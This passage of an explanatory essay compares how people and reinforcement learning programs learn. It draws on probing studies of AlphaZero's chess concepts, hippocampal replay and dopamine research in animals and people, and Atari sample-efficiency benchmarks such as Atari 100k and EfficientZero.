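Here z is the list of 16,384 activations in the layer, b is a constant, and w is a list of weights, most of which the fitting procedure pushes to zero. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts the result into a probability. The researchers tested the probe on 30,000 positions not used in the fitting. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing. They kept the formula simple so that it couldn't learn much chess of its own and had to rely on what the network had already computed. Probes fitted to the raw board and to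 an untrained network usually scored low, so the later improvement must have come from training.

For many concepts, the probe's score stayed low until about step 32,000 and then rose quickly. By step 64,000, the probe predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with a score above 0.75.

The researchers also examined which concepts went along with AlphaZero's own evaluation, the number v that estimates the result of the game. They predicted v from a weighted sum of six Stockfish concepts and followed the weights through training. Material (the combined worth of the pieces) and space had measurable weights by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) had no measurable weight until after step 8,000, and their weights grew substantially only from step 32,000. After 128,000 steps, the relative values of the individual pieces settled close to those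 in beginners' books.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, found much the same order by studying games between the saved copies before he saw any of these results. In his view, the copy from step 16,000 valued pieces only crudely. The copy from step 32,000 valued them soundly, and beat the earlier copy in all 100 games. The copy from step 64,000 handled king safety better. By step 128,000, AlphaZero could predict which attacks would work, so it sometimes accepted a sacrificed piece, defended accurately and won.

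Human beginners also learn the values of the pieces first, usually because somebody tells them. So the order is roughly what the middle version predicts, but the amount of play is far from what it predicts. Each training step used 4,096 positions, with at most 30 taken from any one game. If AlphaZero used each position about once, it had played at least 270,000 games by step 2,000, when material showed up in its evaluation, and more than four million by step 32,000, when Kramnik thought it had understood material properly. A fifty-year human career comes to 180,000 games, less than a twentieth of the second figure.

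The order in which the concepts are learned, like the concepts themselves, may come from chess, because a player who gives away queens will lose whether or not the king is safe. The researchers also chose what their probes would look for. When they used an automatic method to pick out patterns in the later layers, most of those patterns remained unexplained.

### Finding a concept is not finding its use

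A probe can show that a concept correlates with the network's activity, but not that the network uses the concept to choose moves. For example, a probe can recover Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which concerns the mix of pieces on each side, from the early layers. Yet the score contributes almost nothing to predicting AlphaZero's evaluation, and by the last shared layer the probe can no longer recover it.

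The network may also compute something that tends to accompany the human concept, rather than the concept itself. If exposed kings in a collection of games usually have few defenders nearby, a network that only counted defenders would look as if it understood king safety. The analysis of the evaluation has the same weakness, since it only shows that v rises and falls with king safety.

To test whether AlphaZero uses a concept, researchers would have to change the activations that seem to carry it and see whether the choice of move changes. The preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* explains that this is hard because chess concepts depend on one another, and changing the activations directly may put the network into a state that no real position would produce, where its output would mean little.

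Some of the resemblance to human concepts also faded as AlphaZero got stronger. After about 100,000 training steps, the probes became worse at predicting Stockfish's material score from the later layers. Stockfish's score for threats also became easier to predict for a while and then harder. Stockfish's formulas are only one way of writing down what people know, so this doesn't prove that AlphaZero moved away from human understanding in general. But we would expect this pattern if AlphaZero first learned the textbook idea and then replaced it with something more exact.

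### Two histories of the opening

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* also compares the openings AlphaZero preferred during training with those people have played since the fifteenth century. It measures the spread of first moves in bits. An even choice among White's 20 possible first moves would give log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits.

The spread of AlphaZero's first moves started at 4.32 bits, because the program initially favored no move over another, and fell to an average of 2.86, equivalent to an even choice among about seven moves. Among human players, the spread grew. It is only 0.33 bits in the recorded games from 1400 to 1800, because nearly everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, it had reached 1.87 bits in top-level play, or an even choice among three to four moves.

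The two records cover different things, so this contrast doesn't clearly show a difference between human and machine learning. AlphaZero's record includes its time as a beginner, while the human games that survive from earlier centuries are all fairly expert, and only 135 of them date from before 1800. The human record also describes a whole tradition rather than individual learners, so a fair comparison would need the opening moves of individual beginners as they improved. The random noise in AlphaZero's training also always pushes it somewhat toward continuing to try unusual first moves.

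Repeated training runs are more informative. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, the Berlin defence and a small pawn move on the edge of the board. Experts long thought the Berlin slightly worse but now consider the two about equal. Of four AlphaZero runs that differed only in their random start, two gave the Berlin a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave nearly as much to the pawn move. But when the researchers repeated the probing on a second run, the basic concepts developed in much the same way as in the first. The game therefore seems to determine the order in which basic ideas develop, while chance decides between equally good openings. If chance can lead identical programs to prefer different openings, a mismatch with human opening history is weak evidence that people learn by a different process.

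### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tested whether four grandmasters could learn them from examples alone. Their experiment precisely recorded a short period of human learning.

The researchers' method compares the line of play that AlphaZero's search selects with worse lines that it examined. It looks for a direction in the network's activations along which the selected line scores at least as high as the worse ones at every move. Each direction is a candidate concept, and the positions that fit it become puzzles. The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier copy of AlphaZero that disagreed with the final version on more than 80 per cent of the concept's positions.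 This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27 per cent of the remaining concepts because positions from human games accounted for those concepts about as well as positions from AlphaZero's games.

The grandmasters were all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first attempted a set of puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations but no explanation or label, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

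| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle shows why the ideas were hard to find. A grandmaster put a bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. That small weakness let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later, a bad exchange by the usual piece values. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position, while AlphaZero makes these connections more freely.

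But the experiment had no control group of grandmasters who studied other positions from AlphaZero's games. The players may simply have realised that the answers would be strange and looked for strange moves. The researchers raise this possibility but think it less likely with players who search for unusual ideas for a living. They call the result a proof of concept.

The researchers did run the missing comparison on the earlier copies of AlphaZero. Copies trained on a concept's puzzles improved much more than copies trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, although both groups got AlphaZero's moves as the answers. After 50 passes through a small set of puzzles, a copy reached a level on that concept that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

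Training a copy on well-chosen exercises with correct answers is the closest that AlphaZero's record comes to deliberate practice, and it was far more efficient than having the copy continue to play games. The copy could not have done this by itself, because the fully trained AlphaZero had to choose the exercises and supply the answers. The human students were even more efficient in one respect, since they saw only about four worked examples of each idea, each of them once, though they brought decades of chess experience.

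### The shapes of the curves

Chess players measure strength by Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings predicts the score when the two players meet:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 400 points predicts a score of about 91 per cent.

On this scale AlphaZero's curve has a familiar shape, climbing steeply and then flattening. Silver and colleagues found that it passed Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. The preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* gives numbers for an earlier stretch, from matches that started in ten tactical openings and ten quiet ones. Doubling the training from 32,000 to 64,000 steps gained 365 points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Doubling it again, to 128,000, gained only 152 and 123.

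Under the power law, every doubling of practice cuts a person's time by the same percentage. Similarly, if AlphaZero's odds of winning grew as a power of the amount of training, every doubling would add the same number of Elo points. Its gain fell by more than half from one doubling to the next, so over this stretch its progress slowed more sharply than a power law would predict. Some of the slowdown comes from chess itself, because stronger players draw more often. In the quiet openings, draws rose from 22 per cent of games to 58 per cent, and Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale.

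Human ratings also tend to rise fastest in the early years and then level off, but for reasons that mostly don't apply to AlphaZero. People get jobs and have less time for chess, and their ratings eventually fall as they age. Their opponents improve too, so a player who improves at the same rate as everyone else stays at the same rating. AlphaZero's ratings, by contrast, came from matches against a fixed version of Stockfish and between its own saved copies. Its designers also affected the curve by cutting the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value three times during training, which slowed its learning. Different processes can therefore produce curves with the same shape, just as averaging the two imaginary learners' exponentials produced something like a power law.

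AlphaZero's record shows something like the breakthroughs in human practice. For the first 25,000 training steps it had almost no preference among opening moves, and then within about 10,000 steps it adopted the king's pawn opening as a good one. The change took 1 per cent of the training run and looks like a sudden insight on a graph, but it took well over a million games.

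## Brain recordings: replay in animals, people and programs

If the middle version of the argument is right, brain recordings should also show activity with the same function as a program's update rule. Neuroscientists have two candidates for this activity. One is hippocampal replay, in which brain cells that fired while an animal ran along a route fire again when it rests or sleeps. The other is the release of the chemical dopamine, which rises and falls much like the error in Q-learning.

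### Rats repeat their routes while asleep

Animals need the hippocampus, a part of the brain, to remember places and events. It contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in one spot, so researchers can tell where a rat is by recording enough of them. When the rat stops or falls asleep, these cells fire in short bursts called sharp-wave ripples, which last 40 to 120 milliseconds according to the review *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*.

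Wilson and McNaughton (1994) tested whether the activity during sleep reflects what the rat has just done. They recorded 49, 74 and 69 hippocampal cells in three rats, first during about 20 minutes of sleep, then while the rats looked for food in a box or on a four-armed track, and then during more sleep. Pairs of cells whose preferred spots were less than 16 centimetres apart fired together during the search, and they fired together more in the sleep afterwards than in the sleep before. Pairs with preferred spots further apart showed no such increase. The effect lost nearly two-thirds of its strength about every 12 minutes.

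This comparison of pairs didn't show whether the cells fired in the same order as on the run. Lee and Wilson (2002), in *Memory of sequential experience in the hippocampus during slow wave sleep*, had rats run repeatedly through the same series of places. In the sleep after the run, but not in the sleep before, they found four or more cells firing in exactly the same order as on the run. Each sequence replayed about two seconds of running in about 100 milliseconds, roughly 20 times faster.

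Rats also replay routes while awake, usually forward before a run and in reverse after it. In recordings that Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki published in 2007, 841 of 887 forward sequences occurred at the start of the track before a run, and 395 of 464 reverse sequences occurred at the far end after it. A learner would need a reverse sequence after a reward to pass value back quickly, as in the three-state game.

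Recordings alone can't show that learning depends on replay. *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009) describes an experiment in which rats had to learn which three arms of an eight-armed maze contained food. For an hour after each session, a computer detected ripples as they began and cut them short with an electric pulse. Control rats received the pulses slightly later, outside the ripples. The rats with interrupted ripples did worse in the maze than the controls. In *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning* (2010), each rat learned two similar tasks, and the researchers interrupted its ripples after only one of them. The rats learned that task more slowly.

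The pulses silence all activity during a ripple, so these experiments can't separate the effect of replay from that of other activity in the same burst. The rats also kept learning without the ripples, but less well.

### Do people replay too?

Researchers can put electrodes into human brains only when patients need them for medical reasons, so most human studies measure activity from outside the head. Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2019), in *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They taught 21 people a rule for putting scrambled pictures into the right order. The next day the participants saw eight new pictures, scrambled in the same way. For example, if they saw the pairs CD, AB and BC, the rule gave the sequence ABCD. They then rested for five minutes.

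The researchers had already trained a program to recognise each picture from the brain activity it caused. During the rest, these patterns reappeared about 40 milliseconds apart, in the order given by the rule rather than the order shown on the screen. Sixteen of the 21 people showed the effect. The participants then learned that one of the two sequences led to money, and in the next rest period that sequence replayed mostly backwards, as in rats after a reward.

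Liu and colleagues concluded that people's knowledge of the rule had reorganised the replay. But timing may explain part of what looked like the use of a rule. The two pictures in each pair appeared 300 milliseconds apart, with 900 milliseconds between pairs. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, published in January 2026, simulated the experiment with a model in which recalling one memory brings back others from a similar context, and the context drifts with time. The model's replay also favoured the true sequences.

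A more recent study, *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* (Kern, Nagel and colleagues, 2026), found no replay at rest, although it used the same family of methods as the 2019 study and Raymond Dolan worked on both. Thirty people learned links between ten pictures and then rested for eight minutes in an MEG scanner. The researchers then inserted artificial replay into a recording made before the participants had seen any pictures. The method detected it only when there was more than one sequence per second.

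People in the 2026 experiment may therefore have replayed the pictures without the researchers being able to detect it. The earlier positive results are also harder to trust, because participants would have had to replay very often for the method to detect it, unless something else about the experiment made replay easier to detect. The best evidence that human brains replay sequences comes from the few recordings made inside patients' brains. Kern and colleagues cite two that showed compressed sequences in the motor cortex, an area that controls movement, during rest and sleep.

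Other recent work looks for replay while people are still learning. *Replay in the human visual cortex during brief task pauses* (2025) linked replay to unintentionally learning which pictures tend to follow which. The researchers couldn't decode the pictures from activity in the hippocampus, so this may not be the process others recorded in rats.

### Choosing what to replay

A learner with many memories and little time has to choose between them. The original DQN program made no real choice. It kept the last million steps of play and drew from them at random, so that it replayed each step eight times on average. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, made it favour surprising steps. The probability of replaying step i is

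P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

Here pᵢ is the size of the error when the program last processed that step, plus a small constant so that every step can still be replayed. If α is 0, every step is equally likely to be replayed. At 0.6, one of the values they used, a step with ten times the error is replayed about four times as often. Always replaying the step with the largest error would make the program overfit to a few events, a danger Lin had warned of. Replaying surprising steps more often also skews the program's estimates, so it compensates by making smaller updates from those steps. The new version beat ordinary DQN on 41 of 49 Atari games.

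In 2018, the neuroscientists Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw worked out which memory an animal ought to replay if the aim is to collect more reward. Their answer was the one with the highest product of two terms:

priority = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the animal can expect on each visit to a place because replaying the memory improved its choice there. Need is the number of times it can expect to visit that place, with later visits counting for less.

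Suppose a rat at a junction expects 4 drops of juice on the left and 3 on the right, and always takes the side it expects to be better. It can replay one memory, and it replaces its old estimate with the value that memory implies. Let the need for this junction be 5.

| What the memory implies | Size of error | Gain | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right is worth 6 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| The left is worth 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
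| The left is worth 1 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

All three memories are equally surprising, so Schaul and colleagues' program would treat them alike. But learning that the left is even better than expected doesn't change where the rat goes, so that memory has no priority on Mattar and Daw's account. If the rat were about to leave this maze for good, need would be close to zero and none of the three would be worth replaying.

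The account explains both directions of replay. After an unexpected reward, gain is high for the last step. Once the rat has updated that step, gain becomes high for the one before, so replay goes backwards. Before a run, need is highest for the places just ahead, so replay goes forwards. The account also fits a 2016 finding that rats replay more in reverse when a reward grows and less when it disappears, while forward replay hardly changes. But these results were already known when Mattar and Daw built the theory, so they are weaker support than successful predictions would have been.

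In Mattar and Daw's model, an animal would have to know how an update will change its choices before deciding whether to make it. They did not claim to explain how a brain could do this. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* describes a model that avoids this problem by choosing memories according to how often the animal has had an experience and how the places connect. This model learns almost as well as Mattar and Daw's, and early in learning it often picks the same sequences.

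The theory also assumes that the animal already knows its environment. In *Exploring replay*, Antonov and Dayan (2025) use two slot machines to show why this matters. One is known to pay out 51 per cent of the time, while the other's rate is uncertain, with a best guess of 50 per cent. The original theory favours replaying the known machine, even though the other may be much better and is worth trying. Antonov and Dayan extend the theory to give weight to what the animal could find out.

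Some human evidence suggests that replay helps preserve memories as well as plan. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After learning the result, they replayed paths more if they had visited them less in the recent past. This looks more like keeping old memories from fading than preparing for the next choice.

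Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, tested whether rats give priority to rewards or to surprises in replay. At first, the three arms of their maze gave sugar water on 75, 50 and 25 per cent of valid visits, so the same drink was a bigger surprise in the worst arm. The researchers fitted a Q-learning model to the choices of six rats over 22 sessions, then added simulated replay between sessions. The model predicted the rats' behaviour better when it always replayed the kind of choice with the largest recent error than when it had no replay. Random replay and replay that favoured rewards brought no overall improvement. The advantage of replaying the largest errors disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the trials, so it came from the course of learning rather than the rats' general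 habits.

This is the clearest evidence so far that animals use something like the priority rule in programs. It is indirect, because Roscow and colleagues inferred replay in those six rats from the rats' choices. They recorded cells in three other rats, with mixed results. At rest, the renewed joint activity of pairs of cells within the striatum, an area that helps to assign value to actions, reflected surprise. For pairs linking the hippocampus to the striatum, it reflected how much reward the rat had expected. The researchers didn't include gain times need among the rules they compared, so the experiment can't show whether Mattar and Daw's account fits better than simple surprise.

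### Dopamine and the prediction error

The evidence for an error signal in the brain is older and stronger. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings of dopamine cells in monkeys with the error in a reinforcement learning program. Suppose a squirt of juice is worth 1. The first squirt is unexpected, so the error is 1 − 0 = 1, and the cells fire strongly. Once the monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, the light raises its expectation from 0 to about 1, and the cells fire when the light appears instead. The juice now brings an error of 1 − 1 = 0, and the cells hardly respond. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 − 1 = −1, and the cells fire less than usual.

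Later experiments showed that dopamine can cause learning as well as accompany it. Rats that have learned that one signal predicts sugar water normally learn little about a second signal presented with the first, because the reward no longer surprises them. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine cells when the expected reward arrived, and the rats then learned about the second signal. Roscow and colleagues note that dopamine changes the strength of connections in the striatum, which could be the brain's counterpart of adjusting Q.

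Researchers now dispute how much of dopamine activity the reward error explains. In 2013 Mark Howe and colleagues found that dopamine rises steadily as rats approach a distant reward, even on a familiar route where a simple model would predict almost no error. In 2017 Melissa Sharpe and colleagues used dopamine to make rats link two neutral signals with no reward present, so dopamine seems to help rats learn more than the value of actions.

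In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues argued that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth finding, and that animals then look back from a reward to what came before it. When they gave mice sugar water at random moments, the dopamine response grew with repetition, which the standard error model doesn't predict. Naoshige Uchida, Samuel Gershman and colleagues replied in 2025 that an error-based model explains dopamine in a related experiment if it also represents the waiting time between trials. The dispute is unresolved, but if Jeong and colleagues are right, the best-known parallel between brains and reinforcement learning is partly a coincidence.

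### Does a shared mechanism make the learning alike?

| | Brains | DQN with prioritised replay |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Cells repeat earlier patterns of activity | The program processes stored steps again |
| Order | Forwards or backwards along a route | Single steps, drawn at random |
| Priority | Possibly surprise, or gain times need | Size of the last error |
| Recombination | Sometimes routes the animal never took | Only steps that really happened |
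| What is stored | Not known, but not just a copy of events | Exact records of the last million steps |
| Amount | Not known | About eight times per step |

Brains and programs both reuse memories, and they may also be alike in giving some memories priority. Reverse order is a weaker similarity, because programs can process steps backwards but DQN doesn't. Rats also replay shortcuts they have never run. The closest counterpart in a program is imagined play, as in Sutton's Dyna, on which Mattar and Daw based their theory.

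These similarities mostly don't extend to AlphaZero, which does hardly any experience replay. It also learns from the final result of the game, while dopamine responds from moment to moment, as the errors in DQN and TD-Gammon do. AlphaZero's search before each move is the part most like hippocampal replay, and roughly resembles a rat's forward replay before a run. But that search examines hundreds of continuations, and nobody has seen a rat do anything similar.

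Even for DQN, a shared mechanism is weak evidence of a shared learning process. Schaul and colleagues changed how their program chose memories, but not its network or learning algorithm. If one part can change while the rest stays the same, finding that part in a brain reveals little about the rest. The similarity may also come from the problem, as with the chess concepts that people and AlphaZero share. Any learner with few experiences and some spare time can benefit from reviewing them. Lin published experience replay in 1992, two years before Wilson and McNaughton's recordings, so he can't have copied it from them.

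What the brain replays may matter more than replay itself. Liu and colleagues found that activity representing which sequence a picture belonged to, and its position in that sequence, appeared about 50 milliseconds before the pattern for the picture. They suggest that storing the order separately from the pictures lets people apply a known order to new pictures. DQN's memory has no such separation. Each record is tied to a particular screen, so it is of little use in a game that looks different.

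The animals in these experiments are a problem for the strong version. Rats have hippocampal replay and dopamine signals that resemble prediction errors, but they can't learn chess. People's ability to learn such a wide range of tasks must therefore depend on more than these two mechanisms, so giving a program both wouldn't be enough to make it generally intelligent.

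## Same-game experiments: people and programs trained from scratch

According to the middle version of the argument, people and programs should need roughly similar numbers of games to reach the same level. This is hard to test in chess, because people take decades to master it and nobody has a full record of the games they played. Atari games are more convenient because a person can learn a new one in an afternoon, every game is scored, and researchers can measure exactly how long each side has played. The programs in this section all trained from scratch, meaning they started from random settings and had learned nothing from other games or human text.

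### Frostbite in 2016

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, made the best-known comparison, using the 1983 game Frostbite. The player builds an igloo by jumping across ice floes that drift left and right. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue, and blue floes add nothing. The player must also dodge birds and bears and get inside the finished igloo before time runs out. The game requires planning several jumps ahead, and DQN played it badly.

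DQN played 200 million frames of Frostbite, or about 924 hours, and trained on each frame about eight more times through experience replay. A professional games tester practised for about two hours and averaged 4,335 points. DQN scored less than 10 per cent of that average, with almost 500 times as much play.

Later versions of DQN did much better. The version with Schaul and colleagues' prioritised replay ended at 83 per cent of the tester's score, and one that also had a better network design reached 96 per cent. But they still learned slowly, as the prioritised version's record shows.

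| Hours of play | Share of the tester's score |
|---|---|
| 2 | Under 3.5% (random play gets about 1.5%) |
| 116 | About 19% |
| 231 | About 46% |
| 924 | 83% |

Two of the researchers, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, also played the game after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Ullman scored 3,520 after about 5 minutes of practice, 3,510 after 10, and 7,810 after 15. Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after about 5 minutes, 4,920 after 10 to 15, and 6,710 after no more than 20.

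The test was informal. It had only two players, both knew which result would help their paper, and their scores come from single sessions, while the tester's is an average of 30. Single sessions are clearly noisy, since Ullman's score did not change at first and then more than doubled. But 924 hours is about 3,700 times as long as 15 minutes, and noise cannot plausibly explain a gap that large.

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, collected better data from 127 people recruited online. To avoid testing only games that suit people, they chose two where people beat the best DQN-type program of the time (Frostbite and Venture) and two where the program eventually beats people (Amidar and Stargunner). Each participant played one game that was new to them for at least 15 minutes. They were told which keys to use and had to work out the rest.

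People did better than random play within the first minute. Within 15 minutes, they reached the professional tester's level in three of the four games and had made good progress toward it in the fourth, Amidar. In all four, they passed the score the program reached after 115 hours within a few minutes. The human curves somewhat overstate how well people played, because they show each person's best score so far, which can never go down. This could make people seem to reach the tester's level earlier than they did, but it can hardly explain the gap between a few minutes and 115 hours.

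### Two hours of play each

Engineers then set out to close the gap. Atari 100k, a benchmark from Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues, gives a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so at 60 frames a second this comes to 1.85 hours of play, close to what the tester had. Researchers convert the result in each game into a human-normalised score:

score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

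A score of 0 means no better than random play, and 1 means as good as the human. The human is still that one professional tester, whose results *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists for all 26 games. In *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, Fan (2021) argues that these results underestimate what people can do and prefers to compare programs with human world records. For learning speed, though, the comparison is reasonable, because the program and the tester each had two hours of play. "Superhuman" on this benchmark means only better than one tester with two hours' practice, and Ullman and Tenenbaum passed that level in Frostbite with much less.

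EfficientZero was the first program to pass the human on both mean and median. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports a mean of 1.90, a median of 1.16, and scores above the human's in 14 of the 26 games. DQN had a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96 on the same games, after 500 times as much play. In five or six years, the playing time programs needed for roughly the same overall result fell from about 900 hours to about two.

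EfficientZero learns a model of the game that uses a compressed description instead of the actual pixels. Before each action it searches inside this model, much as AlphaZero searches using the rules its designers supplied. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to simulated robots and changed how the program learns from old experience. The program goes back to a stored step, searches forward from it with its current model, and uses the result as a new estimate of how good that step was. This lets it learn from games it played badly early on.

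EfficientZero V2's mean human-normalized score on Atari 100k was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. It beat the human score in only 15 of the 26 games, so the mean does not show that it generally learned more than twice as well as a person.

Breakout shows how both can be true. Random play scores 1.7 points and the tester scored 30.5, so the normalised score rises by 1 for every 28.8 points. EfficientZero V2 scored 400, a normalised score of 13.8. A program can return the ball with near-perfect timing for as long as the game lasts, which the tester couldn't do. Breakout, Demon Attack, Asterix, Krull and Boxing supply about two thirds of the program's total normalised score over all 26 games, and its mean over the other 21 is only 1.08. (These figures come from the game-by-game scores, which give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, slightly different from the stated ones.) If every score above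 the tester's counted as exactly 1, the mean over all 26 games would drop to 0.66.

The median isn't distorted by big wins, but it also doesn't show how badly a program loses. EfficientZero V2 scored 100 in Private Eye, where the tester scored 69,571, and 1,974 in Seaquest, where the tester scored 42,055. It scored zero in Freeway, in which a chicken must cross a busy road to earn a point. As in Montezuma's Revenge, random play almost never earns the first point. Other programs do solve Freeway, but games with rare rewards or long plans remain the hard ones. The benchmark leaves out the hardest of these, including Montezuma's Revenge. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) note in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that its 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory.

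Programs can master the hard games too with enough play. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the larger Atari set. Fan calculates that its 100 billion training frames equal 52.7 years of continuous play, longer than the Atari console has existed.

### Newer results

Programs published in 2026 have not beaten EfficientZero V2's mean or median score. The table includes BBF (Bigger, Better, Faster), a 2023 program that does not learn a model for planning and instead relies on a large network and very heavy experience replay.

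| Program | Games above the human score | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero (2021) | 14 of 26 | 1.90 | 1.16 |
| BBF (2023) | 12 of 26 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 15 of 26 | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| ITC (May 2026) | 13 of 26 | 1.62 | 0.98 |
| Controlled bootstrapping (August 2026) | 14 of 26 | 1.80 | 1.05 |

ITC, from *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026), learns by imagined play. Its model predicts the next screen partly by copying pieces of the current one, so that objects don't vanish or appear twice. The program in the last row comes from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), which identifies a flaw in ordinary Q-learning. When an action brings a reward, the network also raises its estimate for taking the same action again in the next, similar-looking state. That raises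 the estimate for the first action further, and the cycle repeats. The new program avoids this by calculating the estimate for a rewarded step without assuming that the same action comes next.

In November 2026 Feigenbaum and colleagues improved BBF by averaging the estimates of five networks. Its interquartile mean score rose from 0.84 to 0.96. This measure drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores, which keeps Breakout from dominating. A single network of about the same total size scored only 0.72, so a bigger network doesn't automatically learn from less play.

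Frostbite is still hard for programs after two hours of play. BBF scored 2,385, or 55 per cent of the tester's average, EfficientZero V2 scored 1,136, or about 26 per cent, and ITC scored 267. BBF's score is far above the earlier program's 3.5 per cent, although Lake and colleagues used a stricter test, which started the programs from varied positions. But it is well below what Tsividis and colleagues' players reached in 15 minutes.

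Another weakness of Atari comparisons is that they depend so heavily on one tester. For *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a language model write small browser games, many of them copies of older ones, that people and programs can play in the same form. Twenty people played eight games for 100 seconds each, knowing only the controls. Everyone played the same levels. The researchers then trained two standard reinforcement learning programs and looked for the point at which either matched the people's average.

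At least one of the two programs caught up with the human players in six of the eight games, but the amount of play needed varied widely. It took a million steps in a copy of Flappy Bird and 81 million in CoinRun, a game of running and jumping. If the games run at 60 steps a second, as browser games usually do, that is about 4.6 hours of Flappy Bird and 375 hours of CoinRun. Neither program caught up in Caveflyer or in VVVVVV, where the player flips gravity to move around.

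Nine years after Tsividis and colleagues' experiment, standard programs can still need thousands of times as much play as a person. These programs weren't built for sample efficiency, and Truong and colleagues didn't tune them for particular games, so a program like EfficientZero V2 would probably do much better. The participants may also have played Breakout or Flappy Bird before. On the other hand, the programs only had to match what people scored in their first 100 seconds, which is a low target.

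### Should imagined play count?

EfficientZero V2's two hours include only its play in the real game. In its robot-control tasks, it examined 32 imagined states for each decision. At that rate, 100,000 decisions involve 3.2 million imagined states, not counting the further searches it runs from old experience. Two hours therefore seems an odd measure of how much practice the program had.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks any comparison with people should include the games a program plays in imagination. If AlphaZero turned out to need only 100 real games to learn the rules of chess and could have played the other 40 million "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting, but would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. Byrnes also points out that a person who plays chess in their head has mostly stopped paying attention to the world. For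 people, then, going over old experience takes the place of new experience, while a program can pause the game and review it for as long as its owner keeps it running. Byrnes accepts that the amount of real play is the right measure for an engineer with plenty of computers and little data. Fan's rules for measuring training also count the frames a program uses for modelling the game or planning.

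The reply is that nobody knows how many games people play in their heads, and much of this play could be unconscious. People dream about Tetris after playing it all day, they find solutions after a break, and the hippocampus replays routes without their noticing. If we don't count this practice for people, it seems unfair to count it for programs. EfficientZero V2 also needed only two hours of play in the game itself, whatever it did with that experience.

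This is a good reply for chess, where a player has years of nights in which to replay games, but it works much less well for Frostbite. Lee and Wilson's rats replayed their runs at about 20 times the original speed. If people could do that continuously while also playing, a 15-minute session would give them five extra hours. Tsividis and colleagues' players needed only a few minutes to pass a program that had 115 hours of real play and replayed all of it several times. Human replay would have to be far faster than the replay recorded in rats to make up the difference.

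Recent progress also looks different when replay is counted. DQN made one update for every four steps, while BBF at its best setting makes eight for every step, 32 times as many. If both use batches of 32 steps, DQN replays each step about eight times and BBF about 256 times.

| | Real play per game | Play reviewed in training |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 924 hours | About 7,400 hours |
| BBF | 1.85 hours | About 470 hours |

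Their mean and median scores are nearly the same, so the comparison is fair. BBF needed 500 times less real play but only about 16 times less reviewed play, so most of the saving came from going over the same experience more often. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* describes a drawback of heavy replay, in which a few weights grow until they dominate the network and it becomes slow to learn anything new. Programs of this kind therefore have to reset parts of their networks during training.

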